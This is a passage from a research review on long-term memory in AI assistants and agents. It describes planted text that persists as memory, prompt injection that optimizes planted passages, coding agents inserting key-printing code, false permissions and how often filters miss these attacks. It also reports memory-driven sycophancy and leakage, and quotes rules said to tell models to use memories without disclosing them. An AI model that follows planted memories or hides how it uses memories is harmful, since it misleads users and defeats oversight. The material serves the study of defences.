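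The structured records already listed their source messages, so Cerruti and colleagues tried deleting every record that cited anyone without the power to grant permission. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter also removed valid permissions if their records cited someone without that power alongside the approver. It also missed records that cited the right approver but gave the wrong limits or did not reflect a later revocation.

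An instruction to record only permissions from an authorized approver reduced unauthorized actions to 8.5% in procurement and 11.8% in finance. In cybersecurity it nearly doubled them, to 20.4%, because the writers produced more updates that the software could not save.

Rebuilding from the full history worked better overall, but it used up to three times as many input tokens and its timing mattered. In one procurement test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

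The cases are synthetic and deliberately contain misleading statements, so these rates do not estimate how often deployed agents invent permissions. None of the seven writers came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Keeping the source through the rewriting

The easiest remedy is to store claims in a better format. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) proposes four labelled fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. To test this, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with labelled fields and one with the same information in a bracketed aside, such as "(unconfirmed)". A model then compressed each note together with seven others into a total of 25 words or fewer.

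Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt about a claim 30.3% of the time with fields and 14.4% with an aside. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the aside longer did not help, so the fields' advantage did not come from using more words. The length limits were extreme, and under milder limits Kwon's strongest model had lost nothing in either form. The fields also worked less well when a claim's sources disagreed.

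The kind of text matters too. Kwon reports that 55% of memories from conversational hearsay had lost the signs of how reliable the claim was, compared with 7% of memories from business email. By that measure, the email from J. Ortiz is less likely to lose those signs than a remark in a chat.

Another option is to check each memory against its source before saving it. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a tool that does this and rejects or rewrites a memory that has lost a hedge. About one in four of its warnings on real output is a false alarm. The standard checks also cannot detect invented additions, which accounted for 27 of the 29 bad memories in one labelled collection, so the tool has a separate, optional detector for those.

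Having a model check the memories does not solve the problem either. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined 391 memories and found 78 that the conversation either contradicted or did not support. A Qwen model that saw only the cited passages approved 84.6% of those 78. With more of the history and a stricter procedure, it still approved 76.9%, an improvement that could be due to chance. It approved about 90% of the valid memories, so its approval is only weak evidence that a memory is valid.

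A system can keep the original alongside the rewritten memory and let the agent consult it when needed. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for lessons an agent draws from past tasks. According to one lesson, a household task was complete once an object sat beside a lit lamp, but the record of the original attempt contradicted this. The system links each lesson to a summary of the attempt and to the full record. The agent is instructed to follow these links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt.

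With the links, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it normally solved without memory, compared with 6.5% when it had the same lessons alone. Its average score across eight sets of tasks rose from 87.0 to 90.2. Some of the gain may come from the prompt to follow the links. The lessons cover how to do a task, not who may authorize it, so the result may not apply to permissions.

For the Acme invoice, a link would let the agent open the March email and see that the claim's only source is one message under J. Ortiz's name. The agent would still have to check whether Ortiz wrote it.

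## Is planted text harder to stop once it has become a memory?

Once a planted instruction enters a memory store, it can act in any later session, long after the page or email that carried it has left the context. This makes it harder to detect than an instruction that has to work while the agent is reading its source. It isn't always more effective, though, because memory software loses or fails to retrieve part of what it takes in.

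*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares stored prompt injection to stored cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites. An attacker posts a comment that contains code, the site saves the comment, and the code runs in the browser of everyone who later opens the page. The attacker doesn't need to be present when it runs or know who the visitors will be.

### What changes for a defender

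When an injection takes effect immediately, the planted text and the harmful action appear in the same session, where a monitor or a person can connect them. A poisoned memory can separate the two by days or months. The first session may look harmless, and the later one contains only an ordinary request and a memory.

Besides dropping the source of planted text, consolidation can turn a command such as "send all invoices to this address" into a statement about what the user prefers. A filter for commands would miss that statement.

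An agent also rereads a memory whenever it seems relevant, and the agent's own actions can make the planted text more convincing. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted rules in the files that two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read as memory. One rule asked for code that prints the user's private key in every new Python file. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the code in six of ten first sessions, and in all ten later sessions when the user asked for another file. Gadgil and colleagues say the rate rose because the first file made the code look like normal practice in the project.

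Some agents recognise an attack but leave it in place. Claude Opus 4.7 never added the key-printing code, yet the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. A weaker model that opened the project next could have followed it.

The rules were already in the files when these tests began. In early attempts, Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make the agents change those files by showing them outside text, so getting text into memory may be the harder step for an attacker targeting these products.

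A poisoned memory can also change one decision while the rest of the agent's behavior looks normal. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents outside content containing a planted rule, such as which company to name as the recipient in expense summaries. They then removed the content and gave the agents an ordinary task in a new session. When the agents had kept the rule in memory, they followed it in 59–76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of cases, on average, the agents followed the rule and completed the task without visible anomalies, such as looping or contradicting themselves.

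Those rates leave out the cases where the agent didn't keep the rule. The first task also asked the agent to adopt a convention, which probably made it more willing to save one. In a separate test with Claude Code, the rate fell slowly over four unrelated sessions, from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Following one planted passage through MemoryDojo

Yang and colleagues' *MemoryDojo* provides the most detailed comparison of immediate and delayed effects. It consists of 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks, with each task in its own session. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks belong to one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed series after software has loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory.

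In each run, Yang and colleagues add one passage to one tool result, usually in the first session. The passage is meant to make the agent take a specific action, such as transferring ten dollars to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. Later sessions each start with a fresh context, so the passage can influence them only through the agent's memory.

The share of later tasks in which the attack succeeds is then a product of two rates:

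success per later task = P(retrieved) × P(success | retrieved)

A-MEM retrieved the planted text in 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent did what the attacker intended in 23.39% of those, or about 21% of all later tasks (0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.21). The table shows the results for all five memory systems in the single-domain trajectories, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

| Memory system | Text stored (% of runs) | Text retrieved (% of later tasks) | Success once retrieved (%) | Success per later task (%) | Success in first session (%) |
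|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 25.3 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 23.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 24.2 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 23.1 |

Four of the systems almost always stored the planted text and differed mainly in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM searches notes that can keep much of a session's text, and Memora can return the original record of a session along with a fact drawn from it. Graphiti also kept the text but returned only facts about how entities relate, and in one banking run those facts omitted the planted instruction. Mem0 often lost the text earlier, when it extracted facts from the session.

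In all five systems, the attack was less likely to succeed in an average later task than in the first session. But a stored passage can affect many later tasks. With A-MEM, the attack succeeded at least once after the first session in 45.7% of runs, compared with 25.3% in the first session. With Letta and Mem0, it succeeded at least once later in only 16.7% and 14.5% of runs, respectively, which was still below their first-session rates.

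The successes were also concentrated in certain runs. If each later task with A-MEM had carried an independent 21% risk, about 75% of runs of these lengths would have had at least one success. Only 45.7% did, so some runs must have had repeated successes while many had none.

### Text written for the memory system

Yang and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, revise the planted text so that it would succeed in as many later tasks as possible. The model received a description of each memory system and feedback from practice tasks.

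| Memory system | Success in first session (%) | Success per later task (%) | Runs with a later success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 4.3 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 25.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 9.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 24.7 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

With every system, the optimized text was more effective in later tasks than in the first session, partly because the method selected text for its later effect. The gain came more from greater influence on the agent than from better storage. With Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the success rate once the text was retrieved rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

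The reversal depended on the model. When Yang and colleagues tried the same text on three other models, later tasks were more vulnerable than first sessions in only 5 of 15 combinations of model and memory system, and in none with GPT-5.4 mini. When GPT-5.4 mini used the A-MEM memory system, the attack succeeded in 51.6% of first sessions and 24.0% of later tasks.

Planted text also spread. When an agent carries out a planted instruction, the record of that session can enter memory as a new entry. With A-MEM, 40% of the sessions that retrieved any planted text retrieved at least one of these later entries, with or without the original. Optimization raised the share to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

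### The effect of ordinary history

In the mixed trajectories, the planted text had less effect because it often didn't suit the task. With A-MEM, the attack succeeded in 22.3% of tasks in the domain it targeted and 3.5% of the others. Loading about 50 ordinary conversations first weakened it further:

| Memory system | Retrieved, no history (%) | Retrieved, with history (%) | Success per later task, no history (%) | Success per later task, with history (%) |
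|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 | 38.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 74.4 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

Ordinary memories compete with the planted one for retrieval. When its store already held ordinary memories, Letta went from the most vulnerable system to the only one in which no later attacks succeeded. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories may have affected what Letta put in the memory blocks that stay in its prompt. If these results hold outside the benchmark, a new user's nearly empty store is more exposed than one with months of history.

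A low success rate per task can still add up over a run. With Memora, the attack succeeded in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of runs.

Each system returned a different amount of text, so these figures compare complete configurations rather than ways of storing memories. A model also judged whether a stored entry contained the planted instruction, which can be only partly true when the software has rewritten the text.

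### Refusing to save a memory and refusing to use it

A model can be good at keeping planted text out of memory but much worse at ignoring it once it is there. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *Hidden in Memory*. They first tested models on 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory that text in the document tried to plant. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as always uploading exported files to a certain address.

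They then put false memories into a store alongside harmless ones, whether or not the tested model had saved them, and started a new conversation. The table covers the memories about actions. In one setup, the model decided what to save, and in the other, a separate memory manager did. The last column shows how often the model acted on a false memory in its context when the user's request was about the same topic.

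| Model | Saved by the model (%) | Saved by a memory manager (%) | Acted on once in context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 59.0 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5 | 82.5 | 80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved these memories, but it acted on them 60% of the time when they were already in its memory store. Its caution about saving would have given little protection if another model or an imported file had poisoned the store. It was also less cautious about false preferences and beliefs, saving 64.2% of them when it controlled its own memory.

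The software around the model also affects how many false memories it saves. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. The models acted on a false memory only 6–17% of the time when the user's request was unrelated to it, even though it was in context.

Xie and colleagues found a similar split with five other models and 486 test cases. On average, the agents saved the planted text in 77% of cases, software loaded it into a later session in 86% of those, and the agents acted on it 65% of the time once it was loaded. All three steps succeeded in 42% of cases. GLM-5.1 saved planted text least often (37–57%, depending on the domain) but acted on it 78–100% of the time once it was loaded. Llama 3.1 8B saved it 85–96% of the time but acted on loaded text only 13–40% of the time.

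False facts were the most successful kind of planted text in that study, working from start to finish in 73.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change an agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. Planted preferences did much better in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, so the ranking may depend on how the attacker words the text. Still, the result suggests that attacks consisting only of a plain factual claim, such as "Acme's billing contact is Dana Reyes", are a serious concern.

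### How text enters memory and why filters miss it

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four write channels, or ways for text to enter long-term memory:

- Someone tells the agent to remember something. If the agent mistakes a document for an instruction, the document can do this too.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the agent decides what qualifies.
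- Software compresses the conversation when the context fills up or the session ends. Repeated claims tend to look important and survive.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, which may include a step that an outsider suggested.

Only the first of these needs anything like a command, since in the others the text just has to look useful. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that describes entering credentials on an outside website as standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. An agent could save that as company policy.

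They tested these channels on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, using 3,240 cases and one model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved the planted text in 34% of cases, and the text influenced a later session in 17% of those. The rates for Hermes Agent were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes Agent.

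Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent saves and loads memories. Hermes Agent loads its notes into every session, whereas OpenClaw loads a memory only if it searches for it. The difference was largest for fabricated facts, of which Hermes Agent saved 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%. Saving and loading memories freely also helps an agent remember useful things, so developers can't simply remove that freedom.

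Filters built to catch prompt injection did poorly on text that looked ordinary:

| Filter | Attacks with visible signs caught (%) | Ordinary-looking attacks caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |

Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for the ordinary-looking ones to 46.7%, but also raised its false alarm rate to 5.3%. More training may not solve the problem, because a filter that reads only the email about Dana Reyes can't check who handles Acme's billing. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking entries when the agent writes them to memory and recording each entry's source.

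### What a defence costs

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack and a defence on five memory systems that they adapted to work as email and calendar assistants. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed, and the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague. Across four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted messages, and a planted memory changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time on average (the activation rate).

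Standard prompt injection text from an existing benchmark almost always failed against three of the five systems. It succeeded 1–22% of the time against MemoryOS and 92% of the time against ExpeL, which stores examples of past tasks rather than facts. ExpeL was also the hardest to influence through memory, with activation rates of 28–63%, so a design that is harder to attack through memory can still be highly vulnerable to immediate attacks.

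The contrast between 60% and nearly zero overstates the effect of storage, because the two attacks used different text and Torres and colleagues tuned the memory attack to match likely future requests. *MemoryDojo* offers a fairer comparison because it tests the same passage in the first session and in later ones. In those tests, storage reduced the success rate per task unless the text was optimized for memory.

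PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of the planted messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, uses models to check each memory before the assistant saves it and again when the software retrieves it. The strictest version scores a proposed memory on seven points, including its source and whether it could redirect messages, and a second model looks for signs that an attack has fooled the first. This version let through 15% of planted memories on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the check at retrieval cut overall attack success to below 12% for the three models and to about 20% for Llama.

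The defence reduced measured usefulness only slightly. With A-MEM, the stricter settings lowered the score for matching reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of the four models. Llama lost some useful memories because it also rejected harmless ones. The defence adds one or two model calls for each proposed memory and further checks at retrieval, which the usefulness scores don't reflect. The test simulated a working week, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

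Attackers can undo much of a defense's effect by adapting to it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a system prompt they had optimized to stop models from saving planted memories. It cut the share of false preferences and beliefs that Kimi K2.6 saved from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack revised against the new prompt raised it to 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none in either case. The prompt didn't stop the models from saving memories when users directly asked them to.

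### Attempts in the wild and demonstrations

Companies have already tried to plant memories in real assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to make an assistant remember a company favourably. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to write a summary and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

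The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law. Free tools make the buttons easy to add to a website. Microsoft observed the attempts but doesn't report how many succeeded or measure any harm. Its examples of harm, such as a business that loses its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. It also says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

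These prompts arrive in the user's own message, unlike text hidden in a web page. A memory system that trusts whatever comes from the user would therefore record the company's claim as the user's wish, even if it preserved the source perfectly. To catch this, the software would need to detect that the user clicked a link instead of writing the message.

Gadgil and colleagues describe a more hostile case, reported by the security company Snyk. Attackers published malicious skills (add-on instructions for agents) on a public registry called ClawHub, and the skills altered agents' memory files to make the attack persist. Dash and colleagues also list Gemini and Amazon Bedrock among the systems with real-world incidents, but they cite reports from security researchers rather than victims.

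Gadgil and colleagues report that Cisco demonstrated how a malicious software package could change Claude Code's memory files and settings, affecting every later project. The package altered the files directly, so the attack didn't depend on persuading the model to save anything. Anthropic has since closed that route.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of the 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22. The team had picked attacks that had already worked in its own tests, so the results show that planted memories can get into live products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

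## Can people see, trace and undo the influence of a memory?

To correct a mistake that came from a memory, someone has to notice that the assistant used the memory, trace it to its origin, and remove it along with everything it affected. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users read and delete much of what they store, but their makers don't promise to show every memory that shaped a reply. In tests of 24 agent setups, about a third of the successful removals of a planted memory also deleted a good one.

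### Silent profiles and visible searches

In September 2025, ChatGPT put details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one, as the programmer Simon Willison described at the time. Claude started each conversation without such details and searched past chats by calling a tool, and the user could see each call. Willison preferred Claude's design because it is easier to predict what a model will do if you know what is in its context.

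The two designs have since become more alike. Claude still searches past chats through visible tool calls and links to the chats it refers to, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. But it now also saves memories as separate topics during a chat and carries them into new conversations. Anthropic doesn't describe any similar way for users to see when a reply draws on one of these topics.

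ChatGPT now shows a "Sources" list below some replies, with the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to the reply. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply. People who open a shared link to the conversation don't see the list.

Gemini adds the label "Previous chats" to replies that refer to earlier conversations, but Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* says the label is occasionally wrong. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label "Your saved info" "usually" appears when Gemini has used that information, but warns that this label is occasionally wrong too. Neither warning includes an error rate.

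Users can also ask the model directly. For Gemini, 9to5Google (2026) suggests "Did you use any info from past chats". But the answer is also generated text, and a model's explanation can omit something that affected its response, as some explanations in Kwon's access-control tests did.

A model's visible reasoning can reveal more than its answer, as it did when Yang, Song and colleagues tested Qwen models with a faulty calculator. Neither experiment measured how often models disclose that a memory changed their answer, which users of these products would need to know.

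### Instructions not to mention memories

Some assistants may be instructed to use memories without saying so. *Gemini System Prompt* (mkaramuk, 2026) contains what appears to be Gemini's system prompt from May 2026. Its "Invisible Incorporation" rule forbids openings such as "Since you" and "You've mentioned". Its "Source Anonymity" rule forbids the model from saying where user data came from unless the user asks or the data is sensitive. The stated aim is to "mimic natural human familiarity, where context is understood, not announced".

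This is in tension with Google's public promise that Gemini will try to reference or explain the information it used from connected sources so that users can verify it. An accurate label below the reply could satisfy both.

*Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Sankrityayan, 2026) describes a similar rule in a copy of Claude's prompt from a public archive. The rule bans phrases like "I can see" and "based on your data" so that Claude seems to recall things as a colleague would, rather than read them from a file.

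Neither copy is official, and either prompt may have changed since. Anthropic publishes Claude's core prompts, but they don't settle the question. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about an instruction missing from the published text. By the model's own account, some instructions, including the notes on its memory system, come in separate blocks outside that text.

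It would be tedious if an assistant announced every memory it used, and people may dislike what they see. Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing, said in a remark quoted by Willison that the team first planned to let people see and edit their profiles, but hid them after users objected to descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Hiding the profiles avoided the arguments, but people then couldn't correct wrong descriptions.

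### Memories that distort replies

For *PersistBench*, from February 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a system prompt with 4 to 16 invented memories about a user, followed by a question. The benchmark has 500 cases of three kinds:

- In 200 cases, some of the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life. The model failed if they leaked into the reply.
- In another 200, the question called for an objective answer. The model failed if it deferred to a belief or trait in the user's memories, a form of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).
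- In the last 100, the model needed the memories to answer well, so a model that ignored all memories would fail.

A judge model scored the replies. For the first two kinds, each model answered three times and failed the case if any reply was bad. The table shows the failure rates for four of the models and the median.

| Model | Leakage (%) | Sycophancy (%) | Helpful memory not fully used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
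| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of 18 models | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

Counting one bad reply in three as a failure raises the first two columns. If F is the share of cases that fail, the share of single replies that fail, p, must lie in the range

1 − (1 − F)^(1/3) ≤ p ≤ F

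The lower limit applies if every case is equally likely to fail, and the upper limit if the same cases fail every time. A median of 53% for leakage therefore corresponds to failures in 22% to 53% of single replies, and 97.8% for sycophancy corresponds to failures in 72% to 98%.

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for memories and questions that make models fail, then kept the ones that also made other models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often memories distort ordinary conversations. They consider the sycophancy cases close to real use, but those came from the same search. All the models in the table also have successors.

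The memories seem to have caused much of the problem. Swapping memories at random between cases reduced leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, and turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy.

Showing the model fewer memories can reduce leakage and sycophancy, but it can also make the model much less likely to use helpful memories. In one test, the model received only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0 to 60%, average leakage fell from 50% to 0 and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the memories instead, leakage fell to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed.

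A user can easily miss this kind of influence. Leakage was most common when memories about education affected answers about health, at 61%. If an assistant has stored that its user struggled at school, it might leave a warning out of an answer about a drug's side effects to keep the answer simple. The user would see a clear, friendly reply with no sign that anything was missing. Sycophancy is even harder to notice, because the reply agrees with what the user already thinks. Unlike the judge in *PersistBench*, users don't normally look for the influence of memory.

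The best way to check whether a memory influenced a reply is to compare the reply with one the model writes without that memory. According to Google, Gemini has a similar feature, a "Try without personalization" button that regenerates a personalized reply without personal information. A single comparison is weak evidence, because two replies to the same question often differ by chance. The button also removes all personal information at once, so a user who sees a difference still doesn't know which memory caused it.

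### What a record would need

Suppose the user does work out that the June invoice went to Dana Reyes because of a memory. To judge whether that was a mistake, the user has to find the email from March.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. The survey represents an agent's work as a graph. Some nodes are evidence, such as documents and memories, others are steps, such as searches and tool calls, and the links between nodes have types. In the Acme case, one link would show that the stored line derives from J. Ortiz's email, and another that the line led the agent to send the invoice to Reyes, but neither would show that the email was genuine.

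A memory also changes after the agent stores it, so the record has to cover more than one session. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, propose six questions about every item an agent keeps. Among them are which source, time and transformation produced the item, whether anyone can revise or replace it, and whether the system can reverse decisions that relied on it. Together, the two surveys call for roughly five kinds of information, which might look like this for the Acme line:

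| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Origin | Email under J. Ortiz's name, 3 March 2026, with a link to the message |
| Transformations | Rewritten by the memory software at the end of the session, with the original wording attached |
| Revisions | None, or the date, author and old text of each edit |
| Validity | Unconfirmed; current until another message contradicts it |
| Later effects | Retrieved in June; the agent then sent an invoice to Dana Reyes |

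*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows planted memories from storage to repair, gives an example of why validity matters. An attacker's PDF contains payment instructions marked as valid only until June 30. The agent stores them without the end date, so they become a standing rule, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. If the memory recorded only its origin, someone could trace it to the PDF but would still have to read the PDF to discover that the instructions had expired.

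A memory's later effects are the hardest part to record. Software can easily log that it put a memory into the context, but that doesn't show that the memory changed what the model did. To find out whether it did, someone has to repeat the task without the memory or with a corrected one, as Cerruti and colleagues did in their study of false permissions. Repeating every task this way would be expensive, so it would probably be more practical to log every memory that was in the context and run causal tests only for serious incidents.

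It also matters who writes a record and who can change it, which Wang and colleagues treat as separate properties. A log that software writes at the moment of retrieval is better evidence than a model's later guess about which memory it used, but any log is weak evidence if the agent or an attacker can edit it. In their survey, they found few systems with records that reveal tampering, and no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain from a memory's origin to its effect. Ding and colleagues, who coded 435 works, similarly found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from errors. Neither group claims that its survey covers the whole literature.

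Current products keep only parts of such a record. ChatGPT offers a version history for saved memories on some plans and platforms. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off, but not when a member edits a memory. Owners can't view a member's memories directly, although data exports include them. If someone at the invoicing firm changed the Acme line, an export would show the new text, but the logs wouldn't show who changed it.

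A memory can also become harder to trace if the system changes it between storage and use. Google fits a person's emails and photos into Gemini's context with a method it calls context packing, which selects pieces of information and synthesizes them. So a label that points to the right email may not show the user the wording that the model read.

Moving memories between assistants can remove the record of where they came from. Anthropic's import feature gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant to get a list of everything it has stored about them. The format Willison reproduces includes each memory's date and content but not its source. The prompt also contains a request to confirm that the list is complete, so the user has to rely on the old assistant's own answer.

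### Deleting a memory and what came from it

Deleting one copy of a piece of information often leaves others. The table shows what remains in each product.

| Assistant | What the user does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Deletes a chat | Any separate saved memory from that chat |
| ChatGPT | Deletes a saved memory | Mentions of the information in past chats |
| ChatGPT | Selects "Don't mention this again" | The original chat, file or email |
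| Claude | Deletes a chat | The memories from that chat |
| Gemini | Deletes the chats that mention something | The same information in a connected app |
| Gemini | Disconnects the app | The same information in past chats |

OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT completely to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. Google says that after someone deletes an email or photo from a connected app, the change may take days to affect Gemini.

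Claude's older memory system, which some Enterprise customers still use, keeps one summary of a user's chats, updates it within 24 hours, and drops information from chats that the user has deleted. The new system stores memories as separate topics, which are easier to edit individually, but a topic remains after the user deletes the chat it came from. A user who deletes the chat in which Claude read a poisoned document could reasonably believe that the problem is gone.

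A correction may also leave the old information in place. The Gemini prompt that mkaramuk posted tells the model to let the user's recent corrections "silently override" conflicting data from other sources. If the prompt is genuine, the wrong data can remain in the system, and the correction works only if the model applies it each time.

Ding and colleagues argue that deleting an item should also delete everything derived from it, and that a system should be able to trace outside actions to the stored information that authorized them. For example, if an invoice has already gone to the wrong person, deleting the Acme line prevents the next mistake, but someone still has to contact Acme about that invoice. They will know to do so only if a record connects the invoice to the memory.

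### What repair deletes by mistake

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when an agent repairs its own memory. They used 310 cases covering office work, daily life, and coding and science. They ran each case in 24 configurations, which combined two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes Agent), four memory systems and three models.

Each run started with a store of harmless memories. The agent then came across a planted instruction in a task and saved it in 84.2% of cases. In those cases, Chen and colleagues copied the poisoned store and asked the agent to repair the copy. The request was the same in every case and did not identify the bad memory. A repair succeeded only if it removed or neutralized the planted instruction and preserved the meaning of every harmless memory on a list hidden from the agent.

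| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Planted instruction gone, all required memories kept | 56.1 |
| Planted instruction gone, at least one required memory lost | 30.2 |
| Planted instruction still there, all required memories kept | 6.4 |
| Planted instruction still there, at least one required memory lost | 7.3 |

The agents therefore removed the planted instruction in 86.3% of cases, but in about 35% of those (30.2 / 86.3) they also lost something they should have kept. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), another study of planted memories, would not detect such losses because it measures only whether an agent can remove the planted memories.

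With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, 93.3% of repairs succeeded in OpenClaw but only 24.0% in Hermes Agent. Across all models and memory systems, the averages were about 70% in OpenClaw and 42% in Hermes Agent. How well repair works therefore probably depends on the software that connects the model and memory store to the agent, as well as on the model and type of memory store themselves. The experiment didn't isolate which part of that software was responsible.

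A system that is good at repair isn't necessarily good at resisting attacks. When Chen and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's own memory with A-MEM, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish hardly changed (59.0% and 56.5%), but the share of repairs that succeeded rose from 46.3% to 87.6%.

The test was demanding because the agent had to identify the bad memory itself, and losing a single required memory counted as a failure. But the repair began before the planted instruction had led to any action, which made the test easier because the agent never had to find or reverse the consequences. Each case ran once per configuration, and the judge model agreed with human annotators on about 91% of a sample of results, so small differences between configurations mean little.

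### The advantages of a stored memory

Despite these problems, a stored memory is easier to correct than a claim in a long transcript or a fact learned in training. In a long transcript, the same claim can appear in a tool result, in the model's replies and in the user's questions about them, so deleting the tool result leaves the other copies in place. A fact learned in training has no separate entry to delete, and changing the weights to remove it can affect other things the model knows. Ding and colleagues point out that stored information lets an agent adapt without retraining. This also means people can reverse the change without retraining.

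Deleting an entry by hand also avoids the main risk in *MemSecBench*, where the agent had to choose what to delete. Claude's users can open a list of topics and read, edit or delete each one, and any change applies to every later conversation. ChatGPT's users can highlight a passage in the memory summary and correct it. In June 2026, Google was preparing a similar feature for Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026).

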